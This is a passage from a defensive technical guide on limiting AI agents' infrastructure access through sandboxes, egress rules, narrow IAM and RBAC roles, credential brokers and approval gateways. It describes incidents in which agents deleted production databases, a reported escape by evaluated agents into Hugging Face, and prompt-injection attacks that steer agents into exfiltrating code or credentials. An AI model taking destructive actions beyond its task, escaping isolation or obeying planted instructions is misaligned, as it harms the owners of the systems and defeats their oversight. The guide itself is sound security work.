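The files an agent writes also leave the sandbox. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run a changed script or build step without the sandbox's restrictions. Both products protect the directory where git stores hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically, because otherwise an agent could add a command that runs when the engineer next commits. They can't protect Terraform files or pipeline definitions in the same way if editing them is the agent's job, so a pipeline may later apply an agent's harmful change even if the agent had no network access.

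OpenAI's hosted version of Codex avoids part of the credential problem by removing configured secrets before the agent starts. The secrets are available only during the setup stage, while a script installs software.

### Agent Sandbox in Kubernetes

A working group in the Kubernetes project maintains Agent Sandbox, an open-source controller for agents that run in a cluster. It adds an object type called Sandbox, which describes one isolated pod that keeps its state and has a stable identity. Agent Sandbox also has extensions that provide templates, warm pools and claims.

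Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* shows how these work in the managed version on GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. An administrator writes a template that specifies the image, the memory and the security settings, and chooses how many pods the warm pool holds. A program that needs a sandbox creates a claim. The controller assigns one of the waiting pods to the claim, which Google says takes less than a second, and the pool starts a replacement.

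The template must set `automountServiceAccountToken` to false, so the pod starts without a Kubernetes credential. The pod must also use gVisor, run as an ordinary user and drop the special privileges that Linux can give a process. GKE enforces isolation with two admission policies. Administrators can't change the core policy, which requires gVisor and forbids access to the node's network and files. They can edit or delete the second policy, which covers privileges and resource limits.

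According to Google's page, a GKE sandbox can by default reach the public internet, but not private addresses, the cluster's name service or the metadata service. It accepts connections only from a designated router. This is looser than the default-deny networking Podala Narasimha describes. These rules protect the cluster and the node's credentials well, but code in the sandbox that finds a Railway token or an AWS key can use it, because those services have public addresses. A team that wants default-deny has to write its own network policy, and Google provides templates for sandboxes without any outside connection.

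Google's default also blocks legitimate cloud access. If code in a sandbox needs to read a storage bucket, Google tells administrators to give the pod's service account permission to read it and to open the route to the metadata server, where the code gets temporary credentials. The sandboxed code then has cloud credentials again, and what it can do with them depends on the service account's permissions.

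Teams mainly use Agent Sandbox for code that an agent has written, and the agent often runs elsewhere. In Sandman, for example, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. In Google's development setup, the client uses the engineer's cluster login to create and delete sandboxes. If an agent has a tool that runs kubectl beside the client, those commands never enter the sandbox, so the sandbox's gVisor kernel and lack of a token don't restrict them.

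The three large cloud providers differ most in how much of this they manage for the customer. Podala Narasimha compared them in October 2026 from their documentation:

| | EKS (Amazon) | AKS (Microsoft) | GKE (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed isolation for pods | None; customers install gVisor or Kata | Kata virtual machines, on Azure Linux nodes | gVisor |
| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version | Open-source version | Managed add-on |
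| Outgoing traffic rules by hostname | Not in the standard network plugin; needs Cilium or a proxy | Paid add-on that uses Cilium | Built in, with Google's Dataplane V2 network |
| Reported limit of the hostname rules | None given | May slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod | 50 resolved addresses per hostname |

On EKS the customer also has to patch whatever isolation software it installs. Amazon sells a managed sandbox outside EKS, AgentCore Code Interpreter, which Sandman's team used first. At the time it offered one machine size and no custom images, so a team could not supply its own image containing kubectl and Terraform. The discrepancy over GKE's default network rules is a reason to check the provider's current page before relying on any entry in the table.

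### Rules for outgoing traffic

Egress rules usually start by denying everything and then add exceptions. Podala Narasimha's example lets an agent's pod reach the name service, the model provider and a gateway that makes permitted calls on the agent's behalf. The pod has no route to the Kubernetes API server, so even if someone plants a cluster token in the pod, the agent cannot present it to the server directly.

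Administrators need hostname rules because outside services change their IP addresses without warning. Kubernetes' ordinary network policies work with IP addresses and labels, so the table has a row for hostname rules. A network plugin such as Cilium looks up the allowed names and permits the addresses they resolve to. A proxy, as in Claude Code, checks the hostname the program requests.

Both methods leave gaps. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that this allows domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host when it connects but addresses the encrypted request to a different host on the same infrastructure. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can catch this. Podala Narasimha's Cilium example lets the pod look up any name, so a program can put stolen data into the name it looks up, and an attacker who runs the name server for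 that domain can read it. Restricting lookups to the allowed hosts closes that gap.

The agent must also be able to reach the model provider. Podala Narasimha counts this as a remaining risk because the provider receives everything in the agent's context.

The cloud metadata service, at 169.254.169.254, needs its own rule because it returns credentials. On EKS, Yan and colleagues found that pods without the researchers' outbound rules could still reach it. The nodes' hop limit, the number of network steps a metadata reply may take, was 2. A limit of 1 normally keeps the reply from reaching a pod that has its own network address.

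On virtual machines where engineers run coding agents, the agent's own network rules have to block the metadata service's address. When Codex's network proxy is on, it blocks local and private addresses unless someone makes an exception. Claude Code's proxy refuses an allowed hostname that resolves only to a local address, such as the metadata service's. It skips this check when traffic goes through a corporate proxy or when a command uses the numeric address directly. For numeric addresses, the ordinary approval rules apply, so a user who has approved every host has also approved the metadata service.

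OpenAI says its hostname check reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it. In that attack, a hostname resolves to a harmless address when the filter checks it and to a local one when the program connects. A firewall rule on the IP address works regardless of what the hostname resolved to during the check, so a team should block 169.254.169.254 at the network level even if the agent's proxy also refuses it.

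### A shared hostname and other people's accounts

A sandbox that allows a cloud provider's API hostname lets through requests for other customers' resources as well as its owner's. AWS serves all its customers from the same regional addresses, so the hostname `rds.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com` does not show whose database a request concerns. AWS determines that from the credential that signed the request and the resource the request names. An egress rule that allows the storage service's hostname so that an agent can read its team's bucket also lets the agent upload files to a stranger's bucket. The stranger could supply a key for that bucket in the planted text, so the permissions on the agent's own role wouldn't prevent the upload. Anthropic gives a similar warning about allowing `github.com`, where anyone can open an account and receive data.

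A private endpoint, which is an address inside the customer's own network that leads to one cloud service, narrows this opening. AWS sells it as PrivateLink, Microsoft as Private Endpoint and Google as Private Service Connect. The egress rule can then allow a private address instead of a public one. The address alone doesn't separate one customer's resources from another's, so the owner also needs a policy that does.

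On AWS, the owner can attach a policy to the endpoint that accepts only requests from the organization's own identities to the organization's own resources. An upload to a bucket outside the organization then fails at the endpoint, even with a valid key. AWS's default endpoint policy allows every request, so the endpoint adds little protection unless the owner changes the policy. On Google Cloud, VPC Service Controls draws a perimeter around a set of projects and services and limits where data can flow, even if the caller has valid credentials. In both cases, the network rules should also block the public route, since an endpoint's policy applies only to traffic through that endpoint.

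These policies are worth the trouble for an agent that reads customer data, because without them an attacker could easily take the data out. They would not stop the deletion of `shop-prod`. The organization's own role sent that request and the database belongs to the organization, so the request would pass through the private endpoint and the perimeter, as it did through the hostname rule.

### When the isolation fails

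A bug in isolation software such as gVisor or a virtual machine monitor may let a program escape, and Podala Narasimha lists this among the risks his design does not remove. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that in July, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Teams should therefore keep powerful credentials off the machine that hosts the sandbox, where an escaped program would find them.

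Configuration mistakes can let an agent escape a sandbox even when the software has no flaw. A common example is exposing the Docker socket, a file through which programs control Docker. Engineers may let a sandboxed agent use the socket to build images, but Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the agent access to the host, since it can use Docker to start a new container that can access the host's files.

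Sandman's operators found two such mistakes when they tested their own sandboxes. All six pods labeled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the rules to block it. In another test, the team had blocked the sandboxes' outgoing traffic, but an unrelated pod still ran commands in them because nothing checked who was connecting. The team has since added a token for each sandbox and rules for incoming traffic. With both outgoing and incoming rules in place, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

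Adding one control can also weaken another. Sandman installs its network rules from a helper container that needs permission to change the pod's network settings, and GKE's second admission policy rejects containers that request that permission. To use Sandman's rules on GKE, an administrator would have to relax that policy, ideally for the helper container alone rather than the whole cluster.

An engineer can find most of these mistakes by having the agent run a few commands inside the sandbox. Commands typed into the engineer's own terminal may run outside it. The tests should try to read a credential file, fetch a page from a host that isn't on the list, and contact the metadata service by its IP address. All three should fail. The engineer should repeat them after every update to the agent, because defaults change between versions. For example, Claude Code's proxy began blocking allowed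 hostnames that resolve to local addresses only in version 2.1.284.

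## How can the credentials be narrowed?

The command that deleted `shop-prod` got through the sandbox because the agent held a role that could delete databases. If the role had been read-only, AWS would have refused the request, whatever the network rules allowed. In the notation for total reach, narrowing a credential $c$ shrinks $P(c)$, the set of actions it permits.

Organizations seldom narrow credentials thoroughly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. An unused permission rarely causes trouble while a careful person holds it, so nobody feels much pressure to remove it, but an agent may use it at any time. AWS therefore advises engineers to first decide how much damage they could accept if the agent went beyond its task, and then set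 permissions accordingly.

### Separating the agent from the engineer

The agent should have its own identity, such as a Kubernetes service account or an IAM role that no person uses. An administrator can then restrict or revoke the agent's access without affecting the engineer's, and the server's logs will show which changes the agent made. If the agent uses the engineer's login instead, only written instructions stop it from doing everything the engineer can do. PocketOS had such instructions, and its agent deleted the database anyway. When the agent has its own identity, the server checks each request against that identity's permissions and refuses forbidden ones, even if the model misreads or ignores its instructions.

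The agent also needs its own kubeconfig, with one cluster, one user and one context. An agent can ignore an instruction to stay in development, but if its kubeconfig covers only development, a command with `--context=prod` fails because the file contains neither that context nor a production token. The sandbox must also hide the engineer's original kubeconfig.

Production should be in a separate cloud account. A role in the development account can't touch a production database unless someone has set up access between the accounts, so an agent that confuses two databases gets an error message instead of causing an outage. If Grigorev had put his new site in its own account and given the agent a role only there, AWS would have refused to delete the course platform even with the wrong state file loaded. The engineer should give the agent credentials for the development account only and keep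 the single sign-on session out of its reach, since that session may also give access to production.

### A read-only Role, line by line

This Role lets an agent examine programs in the `shop` namespace, and the binding below it gives the Role to the agent's service account:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: agent-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
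  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: agent-reader
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  kind: Role
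  name: agent-reader
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

The `apiVersion` line selects the RBAC interface. `kind: Role` and `namespace: shop` limit the rules to one namespace.

Each rule names an API group, the resources in it and the permitted verbs. The empty string stands for the core group, which contains pods. The first rule lets the agent fetch individual pods, list them all and watch them for changes. Logs are a subresource of pods and need their own entry, so the second rule adds `pods/log`. The third covers Deployments, which are in the `apps` group and specify which pods Kubernetes should keep running.

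In the binding, `subjects` names the agent's service account and `roleRef` names the Role. The account is in a separate `agents` namespace, so someone who can create pods in `shop` can't run them as the agent. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change `roleRef` once the binding exists.

The Role contains no line forbidding deletion, because RBAC has no deny rules. The API server refuses a deletion only as long as no rule allows it, so if another binding gives the agent's account permission to delete, this Role can't take it away. That binding may not even mention the agent by name. Every service account belongs to the group `system:serviceaccounts`, so anything an administrator has granted to that group also belongs to the agent. An engineer can check for this:

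```
kubectl auth can-i --list --namespace shop \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:agent
```

The Role grants no access to Secrets or `pods/exec` because the agent could use either to get other accounts' tokens. It also avoids the wildcard `*`. Kubernetes warns that a wildcard covers any resource, subresource or verb added later, so a rule that is safe at first may become unsafe.

A `resourceNames` line can limit a rule to particular objects, such as a single Deployment. It can't limit the creation of new top-level objects, partly because the server may not know the new object's name when it checks permission.

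Read-only access can still expose data. Programs log customers' email addresses and sometimes the access tokens in failed requests. A pod's description includes its environment variables, so if a team typed a password there instead of referring to a Secret, the agent's first rule lets it read the password. RBAC can block access to all of a pod's logs but can't remove individual lines. The program's developers have to keep sensitive values out of the logs, or an intermediate service has to remove them before the agent reads the logs.

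### Frey's read-only setup

Simon Frey, a freelance infrastructure engineer, describes in *VibeOps* how he uses Claude under the rule "Read-Only, No Secrets". During an incident, he asks Claude to examine logs and events while he investigates separately and makes any repairs himself.

He creates a service account in a new namespace, so that deleting the namespace also removes the account. He then writes a kubeconfig containing only that account. Claude reaches the cluster through a tool server that uses this file. He pins the server to a fixed version so that an update can't change its behavior during an incident, and turns off its support for multiple clusters.

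Frey also starts the server with a `--read-only` flag, which disables its tools for creating and changing objects. This check runs inside the tool server, so it works only if every tool has been classified correctly, and it does nothing if the agent reaches the cluster another way. The API server checks the token's permissions on every request, whichever program sends it. Frey therefore treats the flag as a second layer. The restricted account is the better choice for a team that has time for only one, although the flag saves the agent from trying changes that the cluster will refuse.

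Frey's setup is broader than the Role above. It uses a ClusterRole and a ClusterRoleBinding, so Claude can read logs in every namespace. Claude can also read ConfigMaps, which store settings and sometimes passwords that belong in a Secret. It can read the cluster's RBAC rules too, which would help an attacker plan a route to more powerful accounts. Frey tells readers to adjust the list. An engineer who supports one team could replace the cluster-wide binding with one for that team's namespace.

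Frey deliberately gives the account a token that never expires. For a debugging session, an engineer could issue a temporary one instead:

```
kubectl create token ai-debugger \
  --namespace debug-access-ns --duration=1h
```

Frey concludes that Claude can't delete his database. That is fair for requests through the tool server, provided that no log or ConfigMap contains a database password. But he saves the restricted kubeconfig in `~/.kube`, beside his ordinary one. If Claude can also run shell commands with access to that directory, it can call kubectl with Frey's own login, so the sandbox has to prevent Claude from using that login.

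### How AWS combines its policies

AWS can apply several policies to one request. An identity policy grants permissions to a user or role, and a permissions boundary limits what identity policies can grant that user or role. A session policy further limits one temporary login, and organization policies limit whole accounts. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that an explicit deny in any of them overrides every allow.

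Let $I$, $B$, $S$ and $O$ be the sets of actions that the identity policies, the boundary, the session policy and the organization policies allow. If an optional layer is missing, its set contains every action. Let $D$ be the set of actions that any policy explicitly denies. For a resource with no policy of its own, the agent's effective permissions are

$$E = (I \cap B \cap S \cap O) \setminus D.$$

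The symbol $\cap$ keeps only the actions found in every set, and $\setminus D$ removes the denied ones. Only the identity policy grants permissions in this formula, so adding a broad boundary to a role with no permissions still leaves it with none.

Suppose a role called `shop-agent` has an identity policy that allows reading and writing storage objects and listing IAM users. Its boundary allows every storage operation and describing virtual machines. The session policy is AWS's ready-made `ReadOnlyAccess`. The organization policy allows everything but includes this rule for roles that carry the tag `Usage: Agent`:

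```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-tfstate/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalTag/Usage": "Agent"}
  }
}
```

| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organization policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an object in `shop-assets` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Describe virtual machines | No allow | Allows | Allows | Allows | Refused |
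| List IAM users | Allows | No allow | Allows | Allows | Refused |
| Write an object to `shop-assets` | Allows | Allows | No allow | Allows | Refused |
| Read an object in `shop-tfstate` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Denies | Refused |

The Terraform state file in the bottom row may contain passwords. A read-only session policy doesn't protect them, because it still lets the agent read the file.

Different people control these layers. A security team can attach a permissions boundary to the agent's role, and it holds even if a developer later gives the role administrator permissions. If the agent uses a developer's role, the boundary would limit the developer too. An organization's service control policy covers every user and role in its member accounts, so it is a good place to block actions that no agent should ever take. The agent must not have permission to change role tags, or it could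 escape rules that depend on them.

Whoever requests a session chooses its session policy. The engineer, or a program outside the agent's control, should therefore make the request and hand over only the resulting keys:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-agent \
  --role-session-name diagnosis \
  --policy-arns arn=arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/ReadOnlyAccess \
  --duration-seconds 900
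```

AWS suggests that custom agents request a separate session for each tool, with a session policy that fits the tool. This works well if fixed code makes the request. But if the agent also has a shell with access to the original role, it can request a new session without that policy.

### When the resource has its own policy

Storage buckets and some other resources can have a resource-based policy, which lists who may use them. These policies can bypass some of the limits above. AWS (2025) sets out the rules in *How AWS enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. Within one account, the effect depends on whether the policy names the role or a particular session of that role.

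Let $R$ be the actions the resource's policy grants to the role, and $T$ the actions it grants directly to the session. Then, for most resources,

$$E = \Bigl(\bigl[(I \cup R) \cap B \cap S\bigr] \cup T\Bigr) \cap O \setminus D.$$

A grant to the role adds to the permissions in the identity policy, but the permissions boundary and the session policy still limit it. Those two limits don't apply to a grant to the session, or to a grant to everyone with a condition that checks for the role's name, even though the second kind looks much like a grant to the role. Organization policies and explicit denies apply in every case.

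If a data team's bucket policy lets the session `diagnosis` write to the bucket, the `ReadOnlyAccess` session policy no longer prevents those writes. An engineer who relies on session policies should search the account's resource policies for the agent's role and session names. An explicit deny is a safer way to block actions the agent must never take. The rules are stricter for encryption keys and role trust policies, which must themselves allow the caller, and different for requests between accounts.

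### Google Cloud and Azure

The other two large clouds have similar parts but don't combine them in the same way:

| Purpose | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating production | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Identity for the agent | IAM role | Service account | Managed identity |
| Granting permissions | Identity policy | Allow policy | Role assignment |
| Limiting one identity | Permissions boundary | Principal access boundary | No direct equivalent |
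| Limiting one session | Session policy | Credential Access Boundary, for Cloud Storage only | No direct equivalent |
| Refusing actions across an organization | Organization policy | Deny policy | Azure Policy, for some changes |

Google's principal access boundary limits which resources an identity can reach, while an AWS permissions boundary can also limit which actions the identity can take on them. Azure Policy rules mainly depend on the resource in a request and take little account of the caller, so they are less suitable for restrictions that apply only to agents. On Azure, it is usually better to give the agent's managed identity a custom role with few permissions, scoped to one resource group.

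### Can AWS recognize an agent's request?

An engineer and an agent can use the same role, and AWS can apply stricter rules to some of the agent's requests. AWS runs managed tool servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The main one, the AWS MCP Server, became generally available on 6 May (AWS, 2026) and lets agents call any AWS API.

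When a request comes through one of these servers, AWS adds two labels, which it documents in its list of global condition keys. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for requests through any managed server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. A policy can deny deletions when the first key is true without affecting the engineer's own deletions. The caller can't forge the keys because AWS adds them itself.

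But the keys mark the route a request takes. When an agent runs `aws s3 rm` in a shell, the request doesn't carry them, so the deny rule doesn't apply and AWS deletes the object if the role permits it. Coding agents usually have a shell, so the keys are a poor replacement for a narrow role.

Condition keys such as `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` are more useful on a role that only the agent has than on a shared one. If the role's identity policy allows actions only when that key names the managed server, the role's credentials are useless in a shell. The agent could still use any other credentials it finds on the machine.

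The conditions are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* gives a policy meant to allow Kubernetes-service operations through one managed server and deny them through the others. Its deny rule applies whenever the server's name is not the approved one. In IAM, a missing name also counts as "not equal", so the rule also blocks engineers who call the service directly. AWS's post on agent access patterns has a corrected version, whose deny rule applies only if the request also came through a managed server.

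Teams could once block the AWS MCP Server by denying actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. AWS now says those actions have no effect, so teams that relied on denying them need to rewrite their rules with the new keys.

Teams that run their own tool server can label its sessions with tags, but they have to trust the server's code to set them. With either method, the labels also help investigators tell an agent's activity from a person's in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. For the managed servers, administrators first have to turn on data event logging.

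### Short-lived tokens

An AWS role session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours and defaults to one hour. The AWS command-line tool creates EKS login tokens that last about 15 minutes. A GitHub App, which is an identity for software on GitHub, gets tokens that expire after an hour and can be limited to specific repositories and permissions.

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A 15-minute token lasts long enough for 100 such deletions in a row, and a five-minute token would still allow 33.

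Expiry works much better on forgotten credentials than on fresh ones. If PocketOS's leftover domain token had expired, Railway would have refused the deletion. Short lifetimes are worth having, but a fresh token also needs narrow permissions.

### Choosing permissions for each task

A fixed role has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it permits too much for most of them. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate because an agent's plan changes as it learns new facts. Choosing permissions when each task starts is also hard, because nobody knows yet what the agent will need. An agent asked to fix a failing build may only have to read a log, or it may have to change code in a second repository.

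If the estimate of the permissions an agent needs is too narrow, the agent keeps asking for more, and people get used to approving its requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. If the estimate is too broad, an attacker who plants an instruction gets the extra permissions.

An October 2026 paper proposes "elastic least privilege", in which the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. A separate program, the issuer, lends each permission for a limited time, up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the paper's example. Holding borrowed permissions uses up a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, and it can return a permission early to save budget. If the budget runs out, the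 issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

The cost per minute is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_g h_g w_g,$$

where the sum covers every borrowed permission $g$. The weight $w_g$ is the 1, 3 or 9 points used earlier to score the laptop. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently made many requests. The fraction $\phi$ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. A session with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic cost and a session with two pays three times. The issuer refuses the third outright, however much budget remains. Returning a permission doesn't reset this, because the agent may still have what it read in its context.

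The paper illustrates the scheme with a simulated coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute. The agent first borrows read access to a public repository for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and returns both after another six minutes. This uses 93 units in total, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

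In a simulated attack, the agent reads planted instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. It borrows read access to one more private repository each minute. By the eighth, this access uses 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5, and the budget can't support a ninth. The issuer combines the request for a ninth and the next 21 requests into one question for the owner. The issuer also refuses both attempts to publish through a pull request, because the session has already combined untrusted text with private data. The budget runs out after about 18 minutes, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

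These numbers come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behavior visible. The simulation used a scripted agent, not a language model, so the figures of 93 and 240 follow from the formula and the script. The paper's central open question is whether real agents would respond to the costs. The proposed test would compare four conditions: no information about privilege, a written instruction to use as little privilege as possible, visible costs, and visible costs with an enforced budget. It would measure task completion as well as the permissions held, since an agent might save budget by leaving its work unfinished.

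The budget limits how many permissions the agent holds and for how long, but it doesn't prevent quick damage. In the attack, the agent held each private repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each use. Their guarantees also require every credential the agent can use to come from the issuer, so they don't cover a forgotten key in `~/.aws`.

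Forbidding this combination would be awkward for an agent that handles incidents, because it reads logs that strangers can write to, those logs may contain customer data, and its repairs change production. The issuer would refuse credentials for an ordinary repair unless the owner made an exception or passed cleaned-up information to a separate session. That restriction seems reasonable given the AIOpsDoom attack, but it means the agent couldn't make repairs on its own.

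A team can get part of the benefit today by using two identities. The agent investigates with a read-only identity, and if it proposes a repair, the engineer issues a short session that permits only that change. By then, the permissions the agent needs are much clearer than when the task began.

### The laptop, recounted

The invented laptop from the discussion of total reach had three cluster logins, which led to 30 actions. Suppose the engineer now gives the agent its own kubeconfig and hides all other credentials. The earlier assumptions still hold. The table counts what the agent can reach with different forms of access to production:

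| Agent's access | Credentials | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original kubeconfig with three contexts | 9 | 30 |
| Production context only, with the engineer's login | 7 | 28 |
| Own service account with the read-only Role | 1 | 3 |
| Read-only Role, plus permission to change the `web` Deployment | 7 | 29 |
| The same, with the `reports` account moved to another namespace | 4 | 5 |
| Read-only Role, plus permission to scale the `web` Deployment | 1 | 4 |

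Removing the other two contexts hardly helps, because the production login gives access to nearly everything. The read-only Role limits access to reading pods, logs and Deployments. This lowers the score from 56 points to 3 on the scale that gives more weight to writes.

Letting the agent change a single Deployment undoes almost all of this narrowing. A Deployment specifies which service account its pods use, so the agent can start pods as `reports`, obtain that service account's cloud role and then assume the deployment role in the second cloud account. A `resourceNames` line limits the agent to the `web` Deployment but not to particular fields within it. If `reports` is in another namespace, the agent can still use the other three service accounts in `shop`, but they allow only one action that its own Role doesn't.

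If the agent only needs to handle changes in traffic, the administrator can grant `patch` on `deployments/scale` for `web`. This lets the agent change the number of running copies but not choose their service account. The agent can still take the shop's website down by setting that number to zero, since RBAC can't allow scaling to three copies while forbidding scaling to zero.

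## Can an agent work without holding the credentials?

An agent can leak even a narrow token. If an attacker plants text that gets the agent to print its token for scaling `web`, the attacker can use that token from another machine until it expires. A credential broker, a service outside the agent's sandbox, prevents this theft by holding the credential itself. It either adds the credential to the agent's requests or makes permitted calls for the agent.

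An attacker can misuse a credential without copying it, and so can an agent that makes a mistake. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that programs in the company's sandboxes for coding agents can ask the engineer's machine to sign logins with an SSH key, but can't read the key. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key, but can still log in to any server that accepts it and that the network rules allow.

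Preventing credential theft is still useful, because it limits the attacker to working through the agent while the session lasts. However, it would not have saved PocketOS's database. If the company had given its Railway token to a broker that added it to every Railway API request, the agent would have found no token in a file, but the broker would still have added the token to the deletion request.

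To prevent misuse as well, the broker has to check requests. If it holds credential $c$ and lets through only the actions in a set $Q$, the agent's direct reach through the broker is

$$P(c) \cap Q.$$

A broker that checks nothing leaves this equal to $P(c)$.

### A proxy that adds the credential

An agent in one of Docker's sandboxes can list the open issues in a GitHub repository without holding the GitHub token. The sandbox contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` in place of the token, and GitHub's command-line tool puts that placeholder in the request. A proxy on the engineer's machine intercepts the request, matches its destination, `api.github.com`, to the real token in the operating system's keychain, and replaces the placeholder before forwarding the request. The proxy then passes GitHub's reply back to the sandbox. When DZone, a site for developers, tested this arrangement,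 the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session, although a search of its environment variables found no key.

An ordinary proxy can't add a credential to encrypted traffic, because it can't see inside the connection. Anthropic explains that the proxy has to decrypt each request, add the credential and encrypt it again, so the engineer must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, as the `fetch` function in Node.js does by default, so their requests skip the proxy and get no credential.

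This method suits only some infrastructure credentials. It works for a Kubernetes token because kubectl sends the token in a header that the proxy can overwrite. It doesn't suit a client certificate, which kubectl uses while setting up the encrypted connection, so the proxy would have to present the certificate on a connection of its own. AWS requests carry a signature computed from the secret key, so the proxy would have to sign each request again. Docker's built-in list covers model providers, coding tools and GitHub, but not AWS or Kubernetes clusters.

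Docker's proxy chooses the credential by hostname, so the agent can do everything the token permits at that host. For GitHub, Docker suggests fetching the token with `gh auth token`, which returns the engineer's own login token. A separate token limited to one repository would be safer. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy that can also supply credentials limited to a particular user.

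A proxy can also restrict requests by address, which works if each operation has its own address. Railway's API uses GraphQL, where every operation goes to the same address and only the request body specifies the operation. To let an agent add a domain but not delete a volume, the proxy would have to read the body.

### A tool server with a few named operations

In the second design, the agent never writes the authenticated request. It calls a tool, and a server outside the sandbox builds the request. Here is the core of a tool that restarts one Deployment, without the code that logs in to the cluster:

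```python
ALLOWED = {("shop", "web")}

def restart_deployment(namespace, name):
    if (namespace, name) not in ALLOWED:
        return "not permitted"
    now = datetime.now(timezone.utc).isoformat()
    patch = {"spec": {"template": {"metadata": {"annotations": {
        "kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt": now}}}}}
    apps.patch_namespaced_deployment(name, namespace, patch)
    return "restart requested"
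```

The agent supplies two strings, `shop` and `web`. The server checks them against its list, writes the current time into the Deployment's description and sends the change using its own service account. The Kubernetes API server checks that account's RBAC permissions and accepts the change. Kubernetes then replaces the pods because their description has changed. The agent receives "restart requested".

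Compare this with a tool that accepts any kubectl command and runs it with the same service account. Even a restart requires permission to change the `web` Deployment, which together with the read-only Role led to 29 actions on the invented laptop. The table assumes that both servers also let the agent use the Role's three read permissions:

| What the server offers | Actions the server's login can reach | Actions the agent can reach |
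|---|---:|---:|
| Any kubectl command | 29 | 29 |
| Three reads and a restart of `web` | 29 | 4 |

The general tool may not even prevent theft. If the server logs in with a kubeconfig, the command `kubectl config view --raw` prints the token, and the tool returns it to the agent. The agent could also change `web` so that its pods run as `reports` and print that account's token to their log, which the agent is allowed to read. A server's author can block these commands, but kubectl has many others. It is much easier to list the few operations an agent needs than every command that could do harm.

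Named operations take work to write, and an agent with only four of them sometimes won't be able to make the right repair, but it can then propose the repair to an engineer. Philogene (2026), in *How to Run Claude Code and Cursor Agents Against Real Infrastructure*, recommends a similarly short list for development work, where the agent can deploy, read logs, run tests and get an environment's address. Even with a short list, an agent can do harm, for example by restarting `web` every minute, which would keep the shop offline.

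### A gateway that grants access after approval

Some repairs are too varied for a fixed list. For these, an access gateway lets the agent request broader access and grants it only after someone approves. An agent that needs to run several commands in the production cluster, for example, sends the gateway a request with a token that identifies it. The gateway verifies the token and holds the request until an authorized reviewer approves it. It then connects to the cluster with its own credential, relays the agent's commands and records them. The agent never receives that credential, so it can't reuse it after the session ends.

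In Podala Narasimha's design, a person approves a single call rather than a session. In his example, an alert reports errors in a checkout service and the agent proposes a restart. The gateway suspends the call until the on-call engineer approves it and its exact arguments, then forwards it to a tool server. This interrupts people more often than session approval, but the engineer knows what the agent will do. In an approved session, the agent can run any command that the credential permits and the gateway doesn't block.

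The gateway should keep its approvals somewhere the agent can't write to. Shah and Kathrotia put active approvals and the audit log in a separate store for this reason.

Sharing one credential among many callers also makes the cluster's own log less useful. According to StrongDM's *Kubernetes (User Impersonation)*, the company's access gateway normally uses one leased credential for a cluster, however many people connect. The gateway's log distinguishes between those people, but the cluster's log shows only the leased account unless an administrator turns on impersonation.

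### When the user has fewer rights than the agent

Suppose Tom is only allowed to view pods, and he asks an incident agent to restart the checkout service. The agent's service account has permission to restart it, so the API server accepts the request. The agent is now a confused deputy, using its own permissions to do something Tom isn't allowed to do. A broker that receives only the agent's identity can't detect this.

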